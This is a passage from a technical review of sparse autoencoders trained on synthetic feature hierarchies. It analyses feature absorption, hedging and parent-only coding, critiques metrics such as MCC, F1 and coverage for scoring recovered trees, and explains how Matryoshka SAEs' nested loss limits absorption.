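The second run is the standard example of partial absorption. The child's latent has a decoder vector of length one and reconstructs a full unit of the child at an activation of 1.27, so it must also add about 0.78 units of the parent whenever the child fires. The parent's latent supplies the rest, which is 0.22 when the parent's strength is 1.00 and 0.12 when it is 0.90. When the strength is 0.75, the child's latent already supplies slightly too much of the parent. The parent's latent can't subtract the excess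 because activations are never negative, so it stays off.

This also makes the parent's latent misleading about the parent's strength. When the child is present, the latent's activation reflects only the parent's strength above a floor, and there is no floor when the child is absent. A reader would be wrong to take an activation of 0.22 to mean that the parent is weakly present, because the parent fired at full strength.

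The paper gives the spread of the parent's strength as a variance of 0.1, which is a standard deviation of about 0.32, while the post gives a standard deviation of 0.1. The post's version fits the table better. With a standard deviation of 0.32, the parent would fall below 0.78 on about a quarter of its firings, and the SAE would reconstruct too much of it on those firings. With 0.1, this would happen on about 1% of firings, so the SAE could lower its penalty with little added error.

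In the third run, absorption causes reconstruction error when the child fires without the parent, because any part of the parent in the child's latent still appears in the reconstruction. The SAE therefore absorbs the parent only partially. By the same arithmetic as before, when both features fire, the child's latent supplies about 0.31 of the parent and the parent's latent supplies about 0.67. When the child fires alone, the reconstruction still contains about 0.30 of the parent. Both latents do, however, fire whenever their features do.

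That depends on the penalty. When the team raised the L1 coefficient from 0.005 to 0.02, the parent's latent went silent on every input with the child. The child's latent then pointed about midway between the two features, so the SAE reconstructed a child on its own as roughly half child and half parent. A leaky hierarchy therefore doesn't protect against absorption, though it does set a price that a weak penalty may not justify paying. (The starting value of 0.005 doesn't match the 0.00003 that the post gives for its general setup, so anyone who repeats this run should try several coefficients.)

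### BatchTopK and tied weights

To test whether absorption requires an L1 penalty, the team trained a BatchTopK SAE with k = 2 on the 12-feature design. The cosine similarities show the same pattern as before, with the child's decoder containing the parent and the parent's encoder containing a negative component of the child. One caption gives k as 12, but this must be a mistake, since an SAE that could use 12 latents on every input would have no sparsity constraint here.

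The team attributes the result to the limit on active latents, since absorption frees a latent on some inputs and the SAE can use it elsewhere to reduce its error. Absorption is especially useful at the rates in this design, because a correct dictionary needs 2.14 active latents per input on average, slightly more than the SAE may use. If the child's latent absorbs the parent, the parent's latent fires on 16% of inputs instead of 40%, and the average drops to 1.90, which is within the limit.

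An L0 budget that is slightly too small can distort an SAE even without a hierarchy. In *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), an SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered the correlated features of a planted dataset whose true L0 was 2, but an SAE with an L0 of 1.8 mixed them. On a larger dataset of 50 correlated features with a true L0 of 11, an SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the features exactly. With an L0 of 5, every latent had other features mixed in, and with an L0 of 18, many latents were correct but others merged features. The BatchTopK result therefore shows that absorption can occur without an L1 penalty, but it doesn't show that absorption would occur with a correct budget. At an average L0 of 2.14, the correct dictionary would reconstruct everything perfectly, so absorption could not improve the reconstruction.

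In all the absorbing SAEs, the parent's latent has the child only in its encoder, and the child's latent has the parent only in its decoder. The post therefore tests tied weights, where each latent uses the same vector for encoding and decoding. A tied latent that detects "parent minus child" also has to output "parent minus child", which ruins the reconstruction when the parent appears without the child. The tied SAE recovered all four features.

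The tied SAE also recovered all ten feature directions under superposition. In this test, ten features share nine dimensions, each feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.1 with every other, and the L1 coefficient is higher, at 0.03. The reconstruction error was no longer zero, because a tied encoder can't adjust its vectors to cancel interference between overlapping features.

A sequel, *Broken Latents*, followed up on signs that tied SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B still seemed to absorb features. It found that tying fails to solve absorption when an SAE has fewer latents than there are true features. This is presumably true of any SAE trained on a language model, so tying works only in an unrealistic setting.

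The four-feature tree is tiny, but flat SAEs also absorb parents on the 20-feature tree.

### How far the proof reaches

The proof covers one parent and one child with orthogonal directions, fixed strengths of 1, a strict hierarchy, an L1 penalty and no bias terms. It compares only SAEs in the δ family and shows that moving along this one path lowers the loss. The paper's stated conclusion assumes that the SAE learns weights of this form. Some other dictionary could have a still lower loss, and the proof doesn't establish that training will find the path.

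Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, removed several of these limits. Dorrell asked which pairs of latents can survive in any solution that no small change can improve, given an L1 penalty and decoder vectors of length one. Let θ be the angle between the decoder vectors of a parent's and a child's latent, $z_P$ and $z_C$ their activations, and $\bar{z}_C$ the average of $z_C$ over all inputs. One necessary condition is that $-\cos\theta$ lies between the smallest and largest values of

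$$\frac{z_C - \bar{z}_C}{\bar{z}_C}$$

among inputs on which the parent's latent is off.

Two independent features easily satisfy this condition. If the second feature fires on 5% of inputs at strength 1, the expression ranges from −1 when that feature is off to 19 when it is on, and every possible $-\cos\theta$ lies in that range. But a child is always off when its parent is off, so the range shrinks to the single value −1. Then $\cos\theta$ would have to be 1, and the two latents would have to point the same way. A correct parent-child pair is therefore never stable under an L1 penalty, whatever the angle between the features. Full absorption restores stability by making the two latents mutually exclusive.

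Partial absorption can also pass this test. In the run with varying strengths, the parent's latent is off on a few inputs where the child's is on, such as the one where the parent's strength is 0.75. Those inputs widen the range again, so instability of the correct solution doesn't imply that an SAE will reach full absorption. Dorrell's conditions are also only necessary, and they assume an ideal encoder that finds the best activations for each input, which a single trained layer may not do.

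The assumption about strengths matters more than it may seem. The δ family still works for other strengths, through the identity

$$z_P d_P + z_C d_C = (z_P - \delta z_C)\,d_P + z_C\,(d_C + \delta d_P)$$

where $z_P$ and $z_C$ are now the true strengths. The activation $z_P - \delta z_C$ must not be negative, so exact reconstruction requires the parent to be at least δ times as strong as the child on every input. With both strengths fixed at 1, that allows full absorption. If the child is sometimes ten times as strong as its parent, it allows a δ of at most 0.1.

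*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) proves a recovery theorem for data without this limit. The data contain many families, and in each one the parent always fires together with exactly one of its two children. Their strengths vary widely, and the child can fire more strongly than the parent. If a dictionary has a suitable cap on active latents and its error is close to the lowest possible, it has latents that fire when the parent does and when each child does. This holds for every family that is common enough compared with the families the dictionary has no room for.

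Their guarantee covers when latents fire, not their directions. The identity also holds for a negative δ, which removes some of the parent's direction from the child's latent and makes the parent's latent fire more strongly. Both latents then fire on the right inputs even though the child's direction is wrong. This error would show up in a test that scores only directions but not in one that scores only firings.

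Dorrell's result doesn't contradict this one, because the two concern different objectives. An L1 penalty falls with any reduction in the parent's activation, so a little absorption always lowers the loss. Under a cap on the number of active latents, absorption helps only if it switches a latent off completely, and when strengths vary independently, one latent can't replace two without error. By this reasoning, a TopK SAE with the right k should absorb less than an L1 SAE if the child is often stronger than the parent. The four-feature experiments don't test this, because the child's strength is always 1.0 and the parent's stays close to that.

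A third account attributes absorption to training getting stuck rather than to a trade-off. In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) analyse the reconstruction error alone, without an L1 penalty. They show that it has many partial minima, where neither the encoder nor the decoder can improve while the other stays fixed. In their example, one latent responds to border collies and another to the three remaining dog breeds. They prove that if a single latent can respond to every member of a family, an SAE can also split off some member in this way, and they connect such patterns with the partial minima.

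If absorption happens only because training gets stuck, better optimisation would reduce it, but if absorption lowers the loss, better optimisation should produce more of it. The four-feature result favours the second explanation, since the absorbed solution has a lower loss than the correct one. The analysis by Tang and colleagues also approximates the loss by treating features one at a time, which is accurate only if two features rarely fire together. A parent fires whenever its child does, which breaks that assumption, so their example treats "dog" as a group of breeds rather than as a direction of its own.

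### When a penalty removes the children

In the HiPACE paper, Zhang and colleagues derive a threshold for what they call "parent absorption", in which the dictionary keeps only the shared parent direction and loses the children. This is nearly the reverse of what "absorption" usually means, so "parent-only coding" is a less confusing name.

In their generator, an input with k active children contains k copies of the parent direction $v$ and k different residuals, each of length α. The objective is the squared reconstruction error plus λ for every active latent. The team compares two ways of representing such an input:

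- In child coding, every child has its own latent. The k active ones reconstruct the input exactly, at a cost of $\lambda k$.
- In parent-only coding, one latent points along $v$ and fires at strength k. It costs λ, and the k missing residuals leave an error of $\alpha^2 k$.

Parent-only coding is at least as cheap when $\alpha^2 k + \lambda \le \lambda k$. For k of 2 or more, this means

$$\lambda \ge \lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

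If three children are active and α is 0.5, then α² is 0.25 and the threshold for λ is 0.375. At λ = 0.3, child coding has a loss of 0.9 and parent-only coding has a loss of 0.75 + 0.3 = 1.05, so the child latents are kept. At λ = 0.4, the losses are 1.2 and 1.15, so the child latents are dropped. The threshold is 2α² for two active children and falls towards α² as more become active, because one parent latent then replaces more child latents. With a single active child, parent-only coding never has the lower loss.

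Neither option recovers the tree. In child coding, each child's latent contains the parent's direction and no latent represents the parent, which is closer to what Chanin and colleagues mean by absorption. The formula therefore gives the boundary between losing the parent and losing the children. It doesn't predict when a parent's latent will skip some of its inputs, as the team acknowledges in an appendix that distinguishes three meanings of "absorption". They attribute the skipping to the dynamics of L1 training, but the BatchTopK run produced it without an L1 penalty.

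The team checked the formula on 30 combinations of family size and α². They drew 20,000 samples for each combination, with every child firing with probability 0.3, and found the λ at which parent-only coding starts to give a lower loss on at least half of the inputs with two or more active children. The median error of the formula's predictions was 2.6% and the maximum was 5.3%. The check involved no training and computed the same two losses on random inputs, so it mainly tests whether a single value of k can stand in for the whole range of counts.

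The team uses the most common count for that single value, which can give the wrong threshold. In a family of eight, the most common count among the relevant inputs is two, which gives a threshold of 0.5 for α² = 0.25. But about 60% of those inputs have three or more active children, so parent-only coding already wins on most of them at 0.375. The gap between 0.5 and 0.375 is larger than any the team reports, so either their grid has no such family or they computed the count differently. The median count gives the right answer in every case because the threshold falls steadily as k rises.

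As a stronger test, the team trained TopK SAEs on 16 of the combinations. In 12 of them, the SAEs switched between the two codings within one step of the predicted budget. The match can only be loose, because a TopK SAE has a fixed number of active latents and no λ. All four misses were in families of 16 children, where the SAEs kept a latent for the parent alongside latents for the residuals.

The team calls this a mixed strategy. A mixed code with m active latents uses one for the parent and m − 1 for residuals, which leaves an error of $\alpha^2(k-m+1)$ and costs $\lambda m$. For m between 1 and k, it beats parent-only coding if λ is below α², since each residual latent then removes more error than it costs. It beats child coding only if

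$$\lambda > \alpha^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{k-m}\right)$$

which is always above α². No λ satisfies both conditions, so under the penalised objective one of the two pure codings is always at least as good as the mixture.

With a fixed budget, child coding is no longer exact when more children are active than latents may fire. Suppose five children are active, the most common number in a family of 16, with α² = 0.25 and a budget of two latents. Two child latents at their best strengths leave an error of 1.75, because they must fire too strongly to supply five copies of the parent, which exaggerates their own residuals. A parent latent alone leaves 1.25, and a parent latent with one residual leaves 1.0. A tight budget in a large family therefore favours separate latents for the parent and for what distinguishes each child. In the four cells where the threshold failed, the flat SAEs came closer to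 the planted structure than either pure coding would have.

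## Measuring whether the tree was recovered

A dictionary can recover the directions of the features in a planted tree, the inputs on which each feature fires, and the links between parents and children. Recovering one of these doesn't guarantee recovering the others. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove this for directions and firings in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* Even with perfect reconstruction, two latents can point in the same direction and never fire together, or point in perpendicular directions and always fire in proportion to each other.

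In the fully absorbed solution of the four-feature design, the parent's latent is inactive on every input that contains the child. This single clear fault makes the solution a good test case for the usual scores. With unit-length decoder vectors, the parent's latent has direction $d_P$, the child's has direction $(d_P + d_C)/\sqrt{2}$, and the other two latents match their features exactly.

### Reconstruction and directions

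Explained variance compares the reconstruction error with the total variance of the activations:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|a - \hat{a}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|a\|_2^2 - \|\mathbb{E}\,a\|_2^2}$$

The fraction of variance explained falls when a dictionary lacks a feature, by an amount that depends on how often and how strongly the feature fires. In the four-feature design the total variance is 0.33, so an SAE that reconstructs everything except the child scores 1 − 0.05/0.33 = 0.85. The absorbed solution and the correct one both score 1.0.

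A cosine heatmap has a row for each latent and a column for each feature, and each cell gives the cosine similarity between the two. If the dictionary is correct, every row and column has a single bright cell. Separate heatmaps for the encoder and the decoder are more informative than either alone, as the relevant cells of the absorbed solution show:

| | Encoder and parent | Encoder and child | Decoder and parent | Decoder and child |
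|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent's latent | 0.71 | −0.71 | 1 | 0 |
| Child's latent | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Absorption appears as a negative child component in the parent's encoder together with a parent component in the child's decoder. If the parent's decoder contains some of the child instead, hedging is the more likely explanation. A decoder heatmap alone can't show that the parent's latent is inactive, so Bussmann and colleagues also plotted activations. In their plot, the flat SAE's parent latent stays off whenever one of its children fires.

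The cosine between a latent's encoder and decoder vectors measures this asymmetry. It is 1 for every latent of the correct solution and 0.71 for both latents involved in absorption. Zhang and colleagues calculated it for 50 latents of an SAE trained on Pythia-160m, a small language model, and took the median of 0.94 as evidence against hedging. This evidence is weak, because an SAE with tied weights always has a cosine of exactly 1 and can still mix features when it has too few latents. A low cosine is ambiguous too, because cancelling interference between overlapping features may also make an encoder vector differ from its decoder vector.

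Heatmaps become unreadable with thousands of features. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) replaces them with a single number, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso define as

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L, N)} \sum_{(i,j) \in M} |w_j^\top d_i|$$

Here $w_j$ is the decoder direction of latent $j$, L is the number of latents, N is the number of features, and M is the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds this matching without trying every possibility. For the absorbed solution it pairs the parent's latent with the parent, which leaves the child's latent for the child:

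$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{1 + 0.707 + 1 + 1}{4} = 0.93$$

MCC penalises absorption, but it lowers the score of the wrong latent. The parent's latent gets a perfect score because its direction is exactly right, even though it misses a fifth of the parent's firings.

Even a useless dictionary scores above 0, because a random direction in 768 dimensions has a cosine of about 0.15 with the nearest of 16,384 features. An SAE with 4,096 latents can score 1.0 even though 12,288 of those features have no matching latent, because the formula divides by the number of latents or the number of features, whichever is smaller.

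### Each latent as a detector

Firing scores treat each latent as a detector for one feature. Precision is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is present, and recall is the share of the feature's firings on which the latent fires. F1 combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

In the absorbed solution, the parent's latent never fires without the parent, so its precision is 100%. Its recall is 80%, because it doesn't fire when the child is present, which is the case for one in five of the parent's firings. This gives an F1 of 0.89. The other three latents, including the child's, are perfect detectors, so the mean F1 is 0.97.

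That figure depends on how a tie is broken. SynthSAEBench computes its firing scores without the one-to-one matching. It assigns each latent to the feature with the most similar direction, even if another latent already has that feature. The child's latent has a cosine of 0.707 with both the parent and the child. Its F1 is 1.0 as a detector of the child but 0.33 as a detector of the parent, where its recall is only 20%, and the lower score reduces the mean to 0.81. In a trained SAE, tiny errors in the weights determine which score the benchmark reports.

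The tie also affects uniqueness, the number of different features that appear as best matches divided by the number of latents. Uniqueness is meant to detect dictionaries that use several latents for one feature. Here it is 1.0 if the child's latent is matched to the child and 0.75 if it is matched to the parent, although the SAE is the same.

The same arithmetic for full absorption in two larger designs, with all strengths treated as equal, gives:

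| | Four features | 12 features | 20-feature tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of each absorbed parent | 80% | 40% | 40% |
| F1 of each absorbed parent | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| MCC | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Mean F1, ties go to children | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Mean F1, ties go to parents | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| Uniqueness, ties go to parents | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.55 |

In the 12-feature design, the parent's latent misses 60% of the parent's firings, yet MCC is higher than in the four-feature design because the parent's score is averaged with those of ten unrelated features. Comparisons of methods on a tree should therefore report parents separately from other features and use the one-to-one matching when measuring firings too.

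A second weakness is that SynthSAEBench counts any activation above zero as a firing, so partial absorption can leave recall unchanged. For example, *From Flat to Hierarchical* reports that when the planted directions in the 20-feature tree were orthogonal, its flat SAEs fired the right latents on each input, but the parent's activation was too low whenever a child was present. F1 would rate these SAEs as perfect. It would penalise the flat SAE that Bussmann and colleagues trained on their version of the tree, because that SAE switched the parent's latent off altogether.

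These scores have to use the final strengths as ground truth, not the original draws $z_i$. Otherwise a perfect latent would lose recall for not firing on features that the generator had already removed.

MCC and F1 can rank SAEs differently. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench data, covering five architectures at seven L0 levels each. MCC stayed high at high L0, but F1 fell for most architectures once L0 passed an optimum. Extra firings reduce a latent's precision but don't necessarily change its direction.

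The difference is clearer with one of the study's control SAEs, a trained SAE whose decoder rows have been shuffled, so that a latent may detect one feature and output the direction of another. Shuffling doesn't change the set of directions, so it can't change MCC, but it ruins both the reconstruction and the firing scores. Another control uses the planted directions as its decoder and the true strengths as its activations. It scores 1.0 on both MCC and F1, so running it first is an easy way to find bugs in scoring code.

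### Testing for absorption directly

Since the generator records every firing, an experimenter can measure absorption itself instead of inferring it from averages. For a parent P and one of its children C, the test compares two rates:

$$s_{with} = \Pr(f_P = 0 \mid c_C > 0)$$

$$s_{alone} = \Pr(f_P = 0 \mid c_P > 0 \text{ and no child of } P \text{ fires})$$

Here $f_P$ is the activation of the parent's latent, and $c_P$ and $c_C$ are the planted strengths. The first rate is how often this latent is inactive when the child fires, and the second is how often it is inactive when the parent fires alone. The rates are 100% and 0% in the absorbed four-feature solution, and both are 0% in the correct solution.

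| Silent when the child fires | Silent when the parent fires alone | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| rarely | rarely | the latent detects the parent |
| often | rarely | absorption |
| often | often | no latent for the parent, or a threshold that is too high |
| rarely | often | the latent detects children, not the parent |

The second rate distinguishes absorption from ordinary low recall. A latent that misses 20% of the parent's firings at random has the same F1 as the absorbed latent, but both of its rates are 20%.

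To detect partial absorption, the experimenter can divide the latent's activation by the parent's planted strength and compare the average ratios in the same two situations. In the earlier run where the parent's strength varied, the ratio falls from 1.00 to 0.22 when the child also fires and both are at full strength.

One can also check whether the child's latent supplies what the parent's latent leaves out. Its contribution along the parent's direction is its activation times the cosine between its decoder and the parent. In the example, this is 1.41 × 0.71 = 1.0, which is the missing amount. On a language model, Chanin and colleagues had to check this by switching latents off.

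The test should run separately for every parent-child pair, because an SAE may absorb a parent into some children and not others. Rare children need large samples, since a child that fires on 0.05% of inputs gives about 500 cases per million. The test also needs inputs on which the parent fires alone, but the generator that Zhang and colleagues used produces none.

Suvorikova and colleagues have a related measure that lets a latent have more than one partner. They give each latent an energy, its average squared activation, and find the plan for moving the energy of one dictionary onto the latents of another with the lowest total penalty, where the penalty is smaller between latents with similar activations. They designed the measure to compare two SAEs, but the planted features can replace one of them. In the four-feature design, the parent has an energy of 0.25 and the child 0.05, while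 in the absorbed SAE the parent's latent has 0.20 and the child's has 0.10. The best plan sends 80% of the parent's energy to the parent's latent and the other 20%, the absorbed share, to the child's. This holds when the calculation covers only the two features and their two latents. In a full dictionary, the plan has to distribute energy across all the latents at once, and the shares are harder to interpret.

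### Levels of the tree

*From Flat to Hierarchical* is unusual in scoring how the learned directions relate to one another. Its Flat MSE measures how far similarities within a level depart from the planted ones, and its Hierarchical MSE measures unintended similarity between levels. If $w_i$ is the decoder direction of the latent matched to feature $i$, one natural way to write them is

$$\text{Flat MSE} = \operatorname*{mean}_{i \neq j,\ \text{same level}} (w_i^\top w_j - d_i^\top d_j)^2$$

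$$\text{Hierarchical MSE} = \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{different levels}} (w_i^\top w_j)^2$$

The second formula assumes that planted parents and children are orthogonal, as they are in that study. In the absorbed solution, the parent and child latents have a cosine of 0.71, so the pair contributes a squared error of 0.5. Averaging dilutes this error as well, because full absorption in the 20-feature tree affects only 9 of the 99 pairs that cross levels. The resulting Hierarchical MSE is 0.045.

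An SAE's Flat MSE can improve as siblings overlap more, even when the SAE absorbs just as much. If two siblings have a planted cosine of ρ and both of their latents absorb the parent completely, the latents have a cosine of (1 + ρ)/2. The squared error for the pair is then 0.25 when ρ is 0, but only 0.0025 when ρ is 0.9. Costa and colleagues found that flat SAEs still captured some of the similarity between children at a planted similarity of 0.9. Part of that similarity may come from the parent's direction, which the children's latents share.

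### Links between parents and children

Neither of these errors tests whether a child belongs to the right parent. The obvious evidence for a link is that the child fires only when the parent does. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, call the relevant quantity activation coverage, the share of the child latent's firings on which the parent's latent also fires:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\#\{x : f_p(x) > 0 \text{ and } f_c(x) > 0\}}{\#\{x : f_c(x) > 0\}}$$

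They show that high coverage is not enough to identify a latent's parent. One dense latent in an SAE they trained on GPT-2 small, a small language model, fires on 20% of tokens without any evident meaning. Its decoder lies close to the direction along which the activations vary most. Many narrower latents fire only when it does, so it counts as their parent by coverage. For each of the ten with the highest coverage, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to find the direction that best predicts when that latent fires. In similarity to these directions, the dense latent's decoder ranked only within the top 20,000 of about 24,600 latents.

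Density alone can't explain the perfect coverage in this example, because a latent that fires on a random 20% of tokens would cover only 20% of another latent's firings. The example comes from a Tree SAE, which switches a child off unless its assigned parent fires, so any child assigned to the dense latent has perfect coverage by construction. Density can still inflate coverage, since a latent that fires on every input covers all the others perfectly. Comparing coverage with the parent's overall firing rate removes this case. In the four-feature design, the planted parent fires 25% of the time, and it covers 100% of the child's firings but only 25% of an unrelated feature's.

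Another of their examples remains after that correction. A latent for times, such as "today" and "morning", covers two narrower latents with related meanings, but also one that fires on "Republican" and "Democrat". The time latent fires only weakly on the political words, but coverage counts weak and strong firings equally.

Cao and colleagues therefore add a reconstruction condition. With $d_c^*$ as the probe's direction for the child, and $w_p$ and $w_c$ as the decoder directions of the two latents, the score is

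$$S = \min(d_c^{*\top} w_c,\; d_c^{*\top} w_p)$$

Both latents in a pair have to point partly towards the child's concept. The hierarchy score is the share of proposed pairs in which both decoders are among the five closest to the probe's direction. The method also keeps coverage, because similarity alone can pick the wrong parent. For example, for a latent that fires on "Monday", a latent for prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly" ranked above the time latent.

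Neither condition transfers well to a planted tree. If $d_c^*$ is the planted child direction and the parent is orthogonal to it, a perfectly recovered pair scores 0. If $d_c^*$ is instead the normalized sum of the two directions, the correct and the fully absorbed solutions both score 0.71. Coverage fails in the opposite way from before, because under full absorption the parent and child latents never fire together, so a true pair has a coverage of 0%.

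The experimenter has the list of links in a planted tree, so such indirect evidence is unnecessary. After matching latents to features, they can compute the share of planted links that the method recovers and the share of its reported links that are correct. A tree-constrained dictionary gives its links explicitly. For other methods, the experimenter has to derive them from firings, for instance by choosing as a child's parent the rarest latent that has high coverage of the child and fires with it far more often than its overall rate would predict. Choosing the rarest matters in deeper trees, where a grandparent also covers all of a child's firings. By this rule, the absorbed four-feature solution recovers none of the tree's links, despite an MCC of 0.93.

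The synthetic studies discussed here don't report such a score. Chanin et al. and Bussmann et al. rely on heatmaps and activations, and SynthSAEBench scores directions and firings. Costa et al. come closest with Hierarchical MSE, which compares whole levels. Cao et al. score individual links, but on GPT-2 small, which has no planted tree to check them against.

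## Matryoshka autoencoders on planted trees

A flat SAE can move part of a parent's direction into the child's latent without losing accuracy, because both latents always contribute to the same reconstruction. A Matryoshka SAE removes this freedom because it is also trained to reconstruct the input from only its first few latents. If the parent's latent comes early in the list and the child's comes late, some of these reconstructions include the parent's latent but not the child's.

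### The nested loss

The encoder and decoder are the same as in a flat SAE, and only the loss differs. The experimenter chooses a set $\mathcal{M}$ of prefix lengths, the largest of which is the full list of latents. The first m latents give the reconstruction

$$\hat{a}_m = b_{dec} + \sum_{j=1}^{m} f_j w_j$$

where $f_j$ is the activation of latent j and $w_j$ its decoder direction. Each prefix has its own loss $\ell_m$, and the total is their weighted sum:

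$$\ell_m = \lambda S_m + \|\hat{a}_m - a\|_2^2, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \beta_m \ell_m$$

Here $S_m$ is the sparsity penalty on the first m latents, and there may be an extra term that revives dead latents. The weights $\beta_m$ come from *Feature Hedging*, by Chanin and colleagues. The original design sets them all to 1, and setting all but the last to 0 gives a flat SAE. The BatchTopK version has no sparsity penalty. It selects the active latents once from the full list, and each prefix uses the selected latents it contains.

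A Matryoshka SAE takes longer to train than a flat SAE, but not many times longer, because the program runs the encoder once, then adds the latents' contributions group by group and records the error at each boundary. With five prefixes, Bussmann and colleagues needed about 50% more time.

Prefix lengths can be fixed or random. For an SAE with 65,536 latents, Bussmann and colleagues fixed them at 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. Latents between two consecutive prefix lengths appear in the same loss terms, so their order within that group has no effect. With random prefixes, the lengths change at every training step, so a latent's exact position matters. Nabeshima's post uses ten prefixes per step: the full list and nine whose lengths are drawn from a truncated Pareto distribution, which favours short ones. Including the full list at each step ensures that the last latents get enough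 training. Nabeshima also sorted the latents at each step by their contribution to the reconstruction, but later found that the method worked about as well without sorting.

### What absorption costs in a prefix

The parent-child pair from the absorption proof shows why the nested loss helps. In that family of SAEs, a number δ sets how much of the parent feature the child's latent absorbs. Every δ gives a perfect reconstruction, but the L1 penalty falls as δ grows.

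Now add a prefix with weight β that contains only the parent's latent. When the parent fires alone, the prefix still reconstructs the input exactly. When both features fire, the parent's latent has activation 1 − δ, and the prefix's squared error is

$$\|(d_P + d_C) - (1-\delta)\,d_P\|_2^2 = 1 + \delta^2$$

The 1 comes from the child, which has no latent in this prefix. The δ² is the price of absorption. With $p_{11}$ as the probability that both features fire, absorption changes the total loss by

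$$\beta\, p_{11}\, \delta^2 - \lambda\, p_{11}\, \delta$$

which is lowest at

$$\delta^* = \frac{\lambda}{2\beta}$$

Without the prefix, only the second term remains, and full absorption is optimal even at a tiny λ. With the prefix, the amount of absorption is proportional to λ. For β = 1, the best δ is 0.000015 at the λ of 0.00003 from the four-feature experiment, and 0.015 at a λ of 0.03. If the prefix has its own L1 penalty, as in the loss above, δ rises by another λ/2. δ never reaches zero, but it stays small unless the penalty is very strong. The child's firing rate cancels out, so δ is the same for rare and common children.

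A penalty on the number of active latents works differently, because it falls only if the parent's latent turns off completely. Each time both features fire, turning that latent off lowers the loss by λ but raises it by β, so the latent should stay on as long as λ is below β.

This protection works only if a prefix ends between the two latents. Otherwise β is effectively 0 for the pair, and absorption is again unpenalized. With random prefixes, β is the average number of prefixes per step that separate the two latents. For 20 latents and nine prefix lengths drawn from a Pareto distribution with exponent 0.5 and rounded down, about 3.4 prefixes on average end between the first and second latents, but only 0.17 between the tenth and eleventh. Nabeshima suspected that absorption could return for this reason when a parent and child have similar frequencies and end up next to each other.

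The order in which the latents learn the parent and child also matters. In the earlier example, the child fires half as often as its parent but five times as strongly. A one-latent prefix then has its lowest error in a direction 78 degrees from the parent towards the child, almost exactly the direction of the two features' sum when both fire. The first latent would therefore represent the child with its parent mixed in, and the nested loss would reward absorption.

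### The toy experiments

Nabeshima trained a flat and a Matryoshka SAE for 20,000 steps on the tree in 30 dimensions, with one latent per feature. Both used a logarithmic sparsity penalty instead of L1. The flat SAE's parent latents did not fire when their children fired. In most runs, the Matryoshka SAE's latents fired whenever their features did. In the other runs, usually one latent, but sometimes a few, got stuck in a wrong state.

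Bussmann and colleagues repeated the comparison in 20 dimensions with 20 latents. They trained for 40,000 steps on batches of 200 inputs, about 8 million in total, and used ten random prefixes per step. The Matryoshka SAE's decoder heatmap has a clear diagonal with small values elsewhere, while the flat SAE's heatmap shows strong similarity between child latents and their parents' directions. In the activation plots, the Matryoshka SAE's parent latents stay active no matter which child fires.

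The setting was favourable because the SAE had exactly as many latents as there were features, and a controller adjusted the sparsity penalty to reach the true L0. Such a controller counteracts absorption, since an SAE that absorbs uses fewer latents, which leads the controller to weaken the penalty. The paper lists the controller among the components specific to the Matryoshka SAE, so the flat SAE may have been trained without one. The controller is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because even a very weak penalty is enough to make a flat SAE absorb. Still, a repeat of the experiment should use the same controller for both SAEs. *From Flat to Hierarchical* reuses the code on a harder version of the tree, which the Matryoshka SAE does not fully recover.

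Even in the successful runs, the match to the planted features was slightly off, in a regular way:

- A parent's latent points a little towards each of its children.
- A child's latent points a little away from its siblings.
- A child's latent also points very slightly away from its parent.
- A parent's latent fires a little more strongly when a child is present.

In the discussion under the post, a participant asked whether random sampling caused the mixing, since some steps contain no prefix that separates a given parent from its child. Nabeshima trained with every possible prefix at every step, but the same mixing appeared, and one of the two runs failed to represent a feature. Nabeshima then proposed that the prefixes themselves cause the mixing. When a prefix contains the parent's latent but not the child's, its error is large whenever the child fires, which pushes the parent's latent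 to represent all its children a little. When the child's latent is present, it has to cancel what the parent's latent adds for the other children. This accounts for the first two patterns, but Nabeshima could not explain the third.

The participant tested a smaller case in which a parent fires on 30% of inputs and has two exclusive children, each firing on 40% of those inputs. A Matryoshka SAE with prefixes of one and three latents showed the same mixing. So did a flat SAE with a single latent, which has no nested loss or child latents. The mixing therefore comes from having too few latents. *Broken Latents* adds an unrelated feature to a similar design, and the single latent doesn't represent it but still mixes in both children. Tying the encoder to the decoder made almost no difference, although it prevents absorption when an SAE has enough latents.

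### Hedging in a narrow prefix

This mixing is hedging, and the smallest tree is enough to calculate it. Let a single latent have a decoder direction of length one, at an angle θ from the parent towards the child. Its best activation on any input is the dot product of that direction with the input. The squared error is then sin²θ when the parent fires alone and 1 − sin 2θ when both features fire. With $p_{10}$ as the probability that the parent fires alone, the average error is

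$$E(\theta) = p_{10}\sin^2\theta + p_{11}(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

and it is lowest where

$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2p_{11}}{p_{10}}$$

In the four-feature design, $p_{10}$ is 0.20 and $p_{11}$ is 0.05, which gives an angle of about 13 degrees. Tilting the latent this far lowers the error from 0.050 to 0.038. The latent becomes slightly wrong on the many inputs with only the parent, but much less wrong on the few inputs with both. This reduces the squared error because squaring gives one large error more weight than several small ones.

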